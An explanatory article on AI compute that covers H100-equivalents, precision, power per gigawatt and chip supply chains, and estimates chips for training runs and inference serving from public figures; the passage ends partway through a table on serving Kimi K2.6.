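# Compute for frontier AI: how many accelerators training and serving need, and how chip stocks are tracked

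## What is AI compute, and in what units is it counted?

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models require. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from chips for drawing images on a screen. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same work. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI chips, their owners and the data centres that house them.

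A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Running the model mostly means multiplying big tables of these weights by other tables of numbers. The individual multiplications hardly depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once, while an ordinary processor can do far fewer.

### Work done and speed

"Compute" can mean either an amount of computational work or the capacity to do it. Engineers count the work, such as that needed for a training run, in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single multiplications or additions of numbers with a fractional part. They measure the capacity of a chip or data centre in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can do each second.

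Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the same computation. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 accelerator that the industry now uses as a yardstick, can do at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years, and 100,000 H100s would need about a month.

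In practice they would need longer, because 1.979 × 10^15 is the chip's peak speed, reached only if every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful model arithmetic, and in well-tuned training runs it is commonly between a third and a half. The rest is lost to waiting for data from memory or other chips, and to poor scheduling by software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that memory bandwidth may limit a chip with a high advertised FLOP/s figure.

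### Precision

A chip's peak speed usually depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, so a speed figure means little unless the precision is stated. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Developers have found ways to make models work with lower-precision numbers, which need smaller circuits and less data traffic. Epoch AI gives a rule of thumb that halving the precision doubles the speed. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists exactly that increase for Google's seventh-generation chip, from 2,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to 4,614 trillion at 8 bits. But the increase depends on the chip's design, and Google's older v5p performs 459 trillion operations per second in either format.

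Companies sometimes compare computing speeds measured at different levels of numerical precision. When Google launched the TPU7x in April 2025, it said that a full "pod" of 9,216 chips offered 42.5 exaflops (an exaflop here is 10^18 operations per second), more than 24 times the 1.7 exaflops of El Capitan, then the top-ranked supercomputer (insideHPC, *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU*, 2025). But Google's figure counts 8-bit operations, while supercomputer rankings count 64-bit ones. A machine that runs at 100 petaflops at 64 bits is more powerful than one that runs at 100 petaflops at 8 bits (Data Center Dynamics, *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood*), so the factor of 24 is not a useful comparison of the two systems.

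Nvidia's data sheets normally quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips numbers that the programmer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. This doubles the figure, so the H100's data sheet lists 3.958 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit numbers, twice what most users get. Epoch AI halves the figure in its data-centre estimates because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity.

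### Memory and networks

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Memory size limits how much of a model fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A program must do about 590 operations with each byte it fetches, the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth, or part of the chip is idle. Training can reach that level because the chip applies each weight to a lot of text at once. Inference, the running of a finished model to produce output, often cannot, because the model generates its answers piece by piece.

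The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte at 8 bits each. Thirteen H100s could just hold them, with almost no room for the working data that training adds. So engineers split both the model and its training text across thousands of chips. At each step the chips exchange partial results and update the weights together, and a chip that finishes early has to wait for the others. The network between them therefore matters nearly as much as the chips. insideHPC reported that Google designed the TPU7x's links for "coordinated, synchronous communication" across all 9,216 chips of a pod. Ten thousand accelerators spread among a thousand owners have the same total FLOP/s as ten thousand in one hall, but nobody could train a frontier model on them in the same way.

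### The H100-equivalent

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For a chip that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. A TPU7x (Epoch AI writes TPUv7) is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100, so 1.5 of them make one H100e.

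The makers' specifications for four chips show how the conversion works and what it leaves out. The B200's 8-bit speed here is half the 4-bit figure SemiAnalysis lists.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 2.3 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
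| Google TPU7x | 4,614 | 2.3 | 192 GiB | 7.4 TB/s |

An H200 counts as exactly one H100, although it has three quarters more memory and over 40% more bandwidth. This matters little for training. Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate and considers them most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

Measuring chips by raw speed alone gives a large error for inference. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI proposes an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold by this index between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.6-fold when counted in 8-bit operations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian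 technology site iXBT, reports that the index rates one GB300, a recent chip from Nvidia's Blackwell family, at eight times an H200, a much larger lead than it has in peak speed. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak compute in mid-2026 but about 73% of its inference capacity as measured by the index.

The index is a model too, based on one demanding task in which an AI agent works with a very long stored text. It doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is. iXBT reports that in a test with an actual AI model, Kimi K3, a GB300 reached about half the throughput the index predicts.

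Software is the hardest thing to account for in any such unit. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese accelerators as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training where they can get them. An H100e of Huawei chips is therefore probably less useful in practice than an H100e of Nvidia chips. The conversion to H100e is also uncertain for Huawei chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found 16-bit speeds for the Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. It found no published 8-bit speed for the newer 910C, and assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed.

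### Chips, racks, sites and gigawatts

News reports count AI hardware in units of different sizes. Server makers often put eight accelerators in one server. Nvidia's NVL72 is a whole rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack. The names are easy to misread. A "GB200" is a pair of B200 GPUs joined to an ordinary processor, and a "GB200 NVL72" is a rack with 36 of these units. Epoch AI has found that when an industry source writes of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 single GPUs. If the phrase meant 50,000 racks, the total would be 3.6 million GPUs.

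Epoch AI counts a group of buildings with AI hardware as one data centre if they are near each other, generally less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings don't have to be networked, so it may not be possible to use the whole data centre for a single training run.

For the largest sites the usual figure is electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts. IT power is what the computing equipment alone draws. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI breaks the total down for data centres with Nvidia's GB200 systems at full load:

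- the server draws 1.53 times as much as its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors and connections;
- all the IT equipment draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, because of network switches and management machines;
- the facility draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment.

Together these give a factor of 2.44. A chip that draws 1,000 watts, a typical figure for a current accelerator, needs about 1,740 watts of IT power and 2,440 watts of facility power. One gigawatt of facility power therefore supports around 410,000 such chips, and one gigawatt of IT power around 570,000. If a press release doesn't specify which kind of power "a gigawatt" refers to, the higher chip estimate is about 40% above the lower one.

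The last factor is the least certain. Epoch AI got 1.4 by averaging two outside estimates, and it uses 1.2 for hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft. The amount of compute a gigawatt can power also depends on the chip. Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia designs the B200 chip but has no factory to make it, so it sends the design to a foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes the processor with lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory and ships it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in one package. A server maker then builds the finished chips into servers. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* includes benchmark results for an eight-chip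 B200 server from Dell. A hyperscaler or a neocloud (a smaller firm, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips) buys the server, installs it in a data centre and rents the capacity to an AI developer. As of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute this way.

Google designs the architecture of its own chip, the TPU. The chip company Broadcom does the physical design, places the orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Google DeepMind trains its models on TPUs, and outside customers such as Anthropic also rent them.

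The number of chips depends on the stage at which they are counted. Chips sold are those the designer has delivered, a number analysts mostly infer from revenue. Chips installed are those running in a data centre, which Epoch AI assumes happens one quarter later. If a building has no electricity yet, its chips sit in a warehouse. In early January 2026, for example, You et al. thought it very likely that Amazon had acquired a million Trainium2 chips for its campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, but could not confirm that all of them were running.

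The company that owns a chip is also not always the one that uses it. Google DeepMind cannot use a large part of Google's compute, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products. OpenAI uses far more compute than it owns. Adding the chips Microsoft owns to those OpenAI uses would count some of them twice. For this reason, Epoch AI keeps separate databases of chip sales, owners and users. It opened the users database in September 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

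### Why anyone counts chips

Accelerators have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights or a clever training method can copy it in minutes. The cooling plant of a large site is visible from space. An H100 cost about $34,000 on release, and Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At the leading AI companies that break down their spending, chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of the total. Supply is also concentrated, with one foundry making nearly all leading chips, three companies making the memory, and one making the most advanced lithography machines.

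Forecasters count chips because the compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and much of that growth has come from using more chips. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to better chips. Governments count chips because they can use them to regulate AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments attach legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of FLOP.

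## How many accelerators does a large training run need?

A developer trains a language model by making it repeatedly predict the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word, and adjusting its weights to improve the predictions. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, so anyone who knows the model's size and the number of tokens can estimate the compute for the whole run. The number of chips needed depends on their speed, how busy the developer keeps them and how long the run lasts.

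### From tokens to FLOP

The standard estimate is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per weight. To make a prediction, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards from the error to find how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, which adds another four operations per weight.

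Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for any one token. A "dense" model uses all of its weights for every token. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which most of the weights are divided into separate groups and each token passes through only a few groups. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). An estimate of its training compute based on total parameters would be about 18 times too high.

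The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, because the computation it needs grows with the length of the text. The error is usually small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek's model, compared with 222 billion from the formula. For Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 2,448 billion, compared with 2,430 billion. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for the Llama model use texts twice as long and give a figure about 9% higher than the formula's. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses the same formula to compare models and calls the result "an estimate, not a measured total".

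Developers often use the formula in reverse, starting with a compute budget and working out what size of model to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its experiments with small models suggested training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean government-funded model with 519 billion parameters. Its developers had about four months, and they calculated the available FLOP before choosing the model's size to fit.

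### From FLOP to chips

The number of chips is the compute divided by what one chip does during the run:

chips = compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it does about 396 trillion useful operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 160,000 H100s, and one of 10^27 FLOP needs about 325,000. The GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems are slightly faster than the B200s in ordinary servers and count as 2.53 H100e each, so about 130,000 of them could do the larger run in the same time.

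Changing one or two assumptions moves these numbers a long way.

| Assumptions | H100s for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | H100s for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 90 days | 163,000 | 325,000 |
| 30 days instead of 90 | 488,000 | 975,000 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 81,000 | 163,000 |
| 30% utilisation instead of 40% | 217,000 | 433,000 |
| 50% utilisation instead of 40% | 130,000 | 260,000 |
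| 8-bit instead of 16-bit | 81,000 | 162,000 |
| 8-bit and 180 days | 41,000 | 81,000 |
| 30% utilisation and 60 days | 325,000 | 650,000 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of eight, though neither set of assumptions is far-fetched. An estimate of the chips needed for 10^27 FLOP is therefore of little use without the assumed run length and precision.

The 8-bit rows are optimistic because they keep utilisation at 40% when peak speed doubles. Memory and networks don't speed up to match, and developers usually keep some of the arithmetic at higher precision. Epoch AI assumes lower utilisation even for 16-bit training. Its comparison of developers' research and training compute uses 15% to 35% for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. At 15%, a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 870,000 H100s.

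### Two runs with published figures

Meta and DeepSeek have published enough to test both formulas on two older training runs, those for Llama 3.1 405B (released in July 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (released in December 2024). DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
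|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (disclosed) | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens (disclosed) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Compute by the formula (derived) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours (disclosed) | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Chips used (disclosed) | 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| Run length if all chips ran throughout (derived) | 78 days | 54 days |
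| Chips by the formula at 40% utilisation (derived) | 14,200 | 1,770 |
| Utilisation over the whole run (derived) | 35% | 35% |

Meta's own compute figure is also 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but Meta probably used the same rule, so the match is weak evidence. Chip-hours are a better test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports 30.84 million chip-hours for the finished Llama model, while 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP should have taken 26.7 million at 40% utilisation. An analyst who knew the length of the run and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 14,200 chips, 13% too few.

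Meta reports a utilisation of 38% to 43%, well above the 35% implied by its chip-hours. Downtime probably explains most of the gap. Meta's figure measures training speed while training is running, but the chips also sit idle during restarts, and the team says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Chip counts estimated from a published utilisation figure will therefore tend to be too low.

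The formula is again 13% too low for DeepSeek-V3, this time because it omits attention arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.9% when they count only the attention arithmetic that the model needs, and 43.7% when they count all of it. Using their 250 billion operations per token instead of the formula's 222 billion, the published chip-hours also give a utilisation of 39%.

DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits but measured its utilisation against the chip's 16-bit peak. The 35% in the table would be 17% if measured against the 8-bit peak. An analyst who knew about the 8-bit training and assumed 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would have estimated that the run needed about 890 chips, less than half the real number.

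DeepSeek's chip-hours may also have been calculated rather than measured. The company gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the 2.664 million total. If it multiplied a typical rate by the number of tokens, the total excludes any downtime.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but the numbers are at least consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate the whole run would take 54 days, which matches the reported chip-hours. Anyone can count the model's parameters because DeepSeek has published the weights, but the number of tokens comes only from the company's own report. The Llama run took about eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek's. Almost all of that difference comes from Llama's much larger number of active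 parameters, and the two companies used their chips about equally well.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Such complete figures are rare for the largest models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining, counts compute as disclosed if the developer gives it to one significant figure, and counts hardware only if the developer gives both the type and the number of chips. In the table below, "derived" means someone calculated the compute from details of the model or its hardware, and "guessed" means the estimate is based on test scores, earlier models, an assumed token count or the developer's total chip supply. None of the totals comes directly from the developer. The last column converts each total into H100s using the first example's assumptions (16-bit, 40%, 90 days), and does not show how many chips the developer used.

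| Model | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Status | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | derived | 7,000 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | derived | 150,000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | guessed | 21,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | over 10^25 | guessed | over 3,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | guessed | 49,000 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | derived | 160,000 |
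| GPT-5 | 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | guessed | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | at least 9.4 × 10^24 | derived | 3,100 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2 × 10^25 | guessed | 6,500 |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | 10^27 | guessed | 325,000 |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. It estimates that the model required 246 million H100-hours, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed how far xAI had scaled up, based on the company's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

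The two estimates for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, are hard to reconcile. H100s running at full 16-bit speed for that long would do 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so utilisation would have to be 57%, well above what Meta or DeepSeek achieved. Measured against the 8-bit peak, it would be a believable 29%. Either xAI did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, or one of the estimates is wrong. The chip-hour estimate alone corresponds to 114,000 H100s running for 90 days, 30% fewer than the table shows.

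The estimates for the other American models are weaker. The figures for GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. When a developer had revealed too little, as with GPT-4.5, Epoch AI fitted curves relating compute to test scores for models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched the unknown model's scores. When tested on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI labels its Claude Opus 4 estimate "speculative"; it reasoned up from a smaller Claude model to a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It gave no number for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because models that reason at length before answering get better scores from the extra computation, which breaks the link between scores and training compute.

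Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, and expected GPT-6 to use more than either. Part of the reason OpenAI didn't train a bigger model was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000, and likely more. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he said that tying up so many for months "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them for users and experiments. On the assumptions of the first example, 200,000 H100s would take 146 days to complete such a run.

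You's forecast was that no pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculates that Anthropic may have reached that scale sooner, using around 10^27 FLOP to train its Mythos model. He based this guess on Anthropic's total compute supply. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos's capabilities, quotes the guess. Its author looked for reliable estimates of recent models' compute and found none.

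The hardware for such a run exists. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could do over 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month at 16-bit precision. That is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, nearly enough to train Grok 4. By September 2026 the largest known data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation it could do 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. The "largest known run" is therefore the largest that outsiders have been able to estimate, and someone has likely trained a larger model since.

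Training compute for open-weight Chinese models is easier to estimate and much lower. DeepSeek's model card for V4-Pro gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, which implies at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP before reinforcement learning. That is about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took and one fiftieth as much as Grok 4. About 3,100 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 104 billion active parameters according to Nvidia, so each trillion training tokens takes 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The table's total for Kimi K3 assumes as many training tokens as V4-Pro, which is a guess.

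### Reinforcement learning

Developers now use a growing amount of compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer that scored well. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained and then extended to longer texts, and all later training took only 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

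The factor of 6 doesn't apply to this stage. Writing a token takes only the two operations per weight needed for prediction, but the model may write many answers for each one it learns from. In a related method that Meta used for Llama 3, the model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and Meta kept the best for training. If the answers are equally long, writing them takes 20 to 60 operations per weight for each token kept, and training on that token takes 6, so most of the computation is inference.

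Inference also uses the chips less fully, because their arithmetic units often wait for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining.

Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^26 FLOP on pretraining at 40% utilisation and 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning at 10%. Reinforcement learning uses a fifth of the compute but takes as much chip time as pretraining. To finish both stages within 90 days, the developer needs about 260,000 H100s, 60% more than the simple formula gives for the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

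Reinforcement learning can, however, use a more varied set of chips. Copies of the model can generate answers on separate groups of machines and send back only the text and scores, which are much smaller than the weights. These machines need updated weights from time to time, but they don't have to exchange data with thousands of others at every step.

### Faults and repeated runs

A training run on thousands of chips stops often. In 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions, and GPU problems alone caused more than half. Because the chips work in step, one broken GPU can force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy.

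Meta lost less than 10% of the elapsed time to interruptions, or at most about 17 minutes per interruption. If chips fail at the same rate, a larger run on 160,000 H100s would have an unexpected stop about every 19 minutes, and losing 17 minutes each time would leave the chips idle for nearly half of the run. Developers at that scale need more reliable hardware, much faster restarts, or software that lets the other machines keep working when one fails. They also need spare chips. Meta's cluster had 24,000 GPUs, and the Llama run used at most 16,384 of them.

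Some faults slow or corrupt a training run without stopping it. A GPU that runs slowly can hold up thousands of others, and Meta had to write special tools to find such machines. Zhao and colleagues worry more about chips that make arithmetic errors without warning, since these errors can spread through a long run and damage the model before anyone notices.

The formula also counts only the run that produced the final model. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of V3, but a developer that does has to repeat the discarded work. DeepSeek also states that its 2.788 million chip-hours, which it prices at $5.6 million, exclude earlier research and tests of the model's design. Small tests can use little compute. The largest models in Meta's experiments to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B took 10^22 FLOP each, less than a thousandth of the final run. The total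 across a whole company is much larger, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run was smaller.

### Batches, networks and several sites

Doubling the number of chips doesn't quite halve the training time. Each training step divides a batch of tokens among the chips, so if a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch, each chip does less work between data exchanges. This lowered Meta's utilisation from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with a batch of 16 million tokens. That batch came to about 1,000 tokens per chip on 16,384 GPUs, and would come to about 50 per chip on 325,000.

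A developer can make the batch bigger, but only up to a point. In a very large batch, many tokens push the weights in the same direction, so the model learns less from each additional token. Large batches can also make early training unstable. Meta began with 4 million tokens per batch and doubled the batch size twice during training.

The network sets another limit. Meta's cluster had eight groups of 3,072 GPUs with full-speed connections within each group, but the network between groups could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the GPUs could send. The engineers therefore divided the work in several ways at once. They split individual multiplications among the eight GPUs of a server, where connections are fastest, gave successive layers of the model to different servers, and ran many copies of this arrangement on different text, since communication between copies is the least urgent.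 DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000, for what Zhao and colleagues call policy and regulatory reasons.

When one site is too small, a developer can split training across several, giving each a complete copy of the model and different text. After each step, the sites must combine their changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, that means sending about two terabytes. This would take 40 seconds over a connection of 400 gigabits per second, the speed DeepSeek gave each GPU, while a training step of DeepSeek-V3 took about 20 seconds. A hundred such connections would cut the transfer to 0.4 seconds. Training over long distances is therefore possible with enough optical fibre between the sites, though a fault at one site can hold up the rest. The sites can also combine their changes less often, which reduces the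 traffic but may make the model learn less from the same compute.

*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of training across several clusters, gives INTELLECT-1 as one example, a small model that a community of hardware owners trained together using software that handled machines joining and leaving. It also treats Llama 3 as decentralised training within one organisation, which is a stretch because Meta's report places all eight groups of GPUs in the same building. Neither example shows how well a frontier-scale run works across distant sites. In 2025, Transformer described training across distant sites as less efficient, and reported that only xAI was thought to have a single site large enough for 10^27 FLOP.

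### Why runs last months

A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, but even the longest runs rarely take more than about six months. The Llama and DeepSeek runs took two to three months. One reason runs aren't longer is that a developer has to commit to the methods and chips available when it starts, and a rival that starts later can use better ones.

This trade-off gives a rough upper limit on the length of a run. Suppose the model has to be ready on a fixed date and the run lasts T years. A longer run gives proportionally more chip time but has to start earlier. If methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of each chip-hour is multiplied by e^(−gT). The run's effective compute is then proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year,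 and that chips offer 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. Then g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years. That agrees with Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

Shorter runs achieve more than their length would suggest. By the same formula, a six-month run achieves 94% as much as an 8.6-month run, and a three-month run achieves 67% as much. With a shorter run, the developer also gets its chips back much sooner, can release the model before a competitor does, and loses less if the run turns out badly.

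Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that it would reach the limit of 8.6 months around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Until then, developers can meet part of the demand for compute by training for longer. At the limit, a run of 10^27 FLOP still needs about 112,000 H100s at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, and any larger run needs proportionally more chips or faster ones. Epoch AI believes that, with some engineering effort, developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way, so they don't need all of them on the first day.

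## How many accelerators does it take to serve a model to its users?

A training run ends, but a company that offers a model to the public needs chips for as long as people use it. How many it needs depends on the traffic and on how much of it one chip can handle:

chips = output tokens per second ÷ output tokens per second per chip

The number of output tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on prompt length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the same chips running the same model produce 40 times as many output tokens with short prompts as with very long ones.

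### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. The chips can process all the prompt's tokens at once, so each time they fetch a weight from memory, they use it thousands of times. This keeps their arithmetic units busy, so the chips' peak arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must read the weights from memory again, and for a single user they do only two operations per weight. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate tokens.

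The chips also have to read a record of the conversation so far. For each token in the prompt and the answer, the model calculates numbers called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. The chips store these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recalculating them at every step. The cache grows with the text. Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, needs about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000 tokens, even with the cache compressed. The compression makes the attention arithmetic in decode three to four times as large, which is worthwhile while memory traffic is the bottleneck.

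### Why providers batch users together

All users of a model share the same weights. A chip can therefore read the weights once and use them to write the next token for hundreds of people. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives the best batch size for the simplest case, a dense model with short prompts on a single chip:

best batch = bytes per weight × peak speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

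With 8-bit weights, an H100 spends as long reading the weights as doing the arithmetic when it serves about 295 users at once. In a smaller batch, reading the weights takes longer, so adding a user costs almost nothing and doesn't slow down the others. In a larger batch, the arithmetic takes longer, so adding a user slows everyone down and the cost per token stops falling. The threshold doesn't depend on the model's size, which cancels out of the formula.

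Mixtures of experts need larger batches, because the chips read nearly all the weights but use only a few of them for any one token. Long prompts make batching less effective, because the chips must read a separate KV cache for each user.

### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GPUs

Epoch AI's study uses the realistic case of Kimi K2.6 running on a GB200 NVL72 rack. The rack can do 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second at 4 bits, and has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which it reads at 576 terabytes per second. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000, somewhat more than the averages of about 6,000 and 800 in traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter. Users must get at least 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed of Moonshot's own service.

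For a batch of B users, the study estimates how long the rack spends on arithmetic and on moving data.

| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Memory traffic (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens per user | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens per user | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
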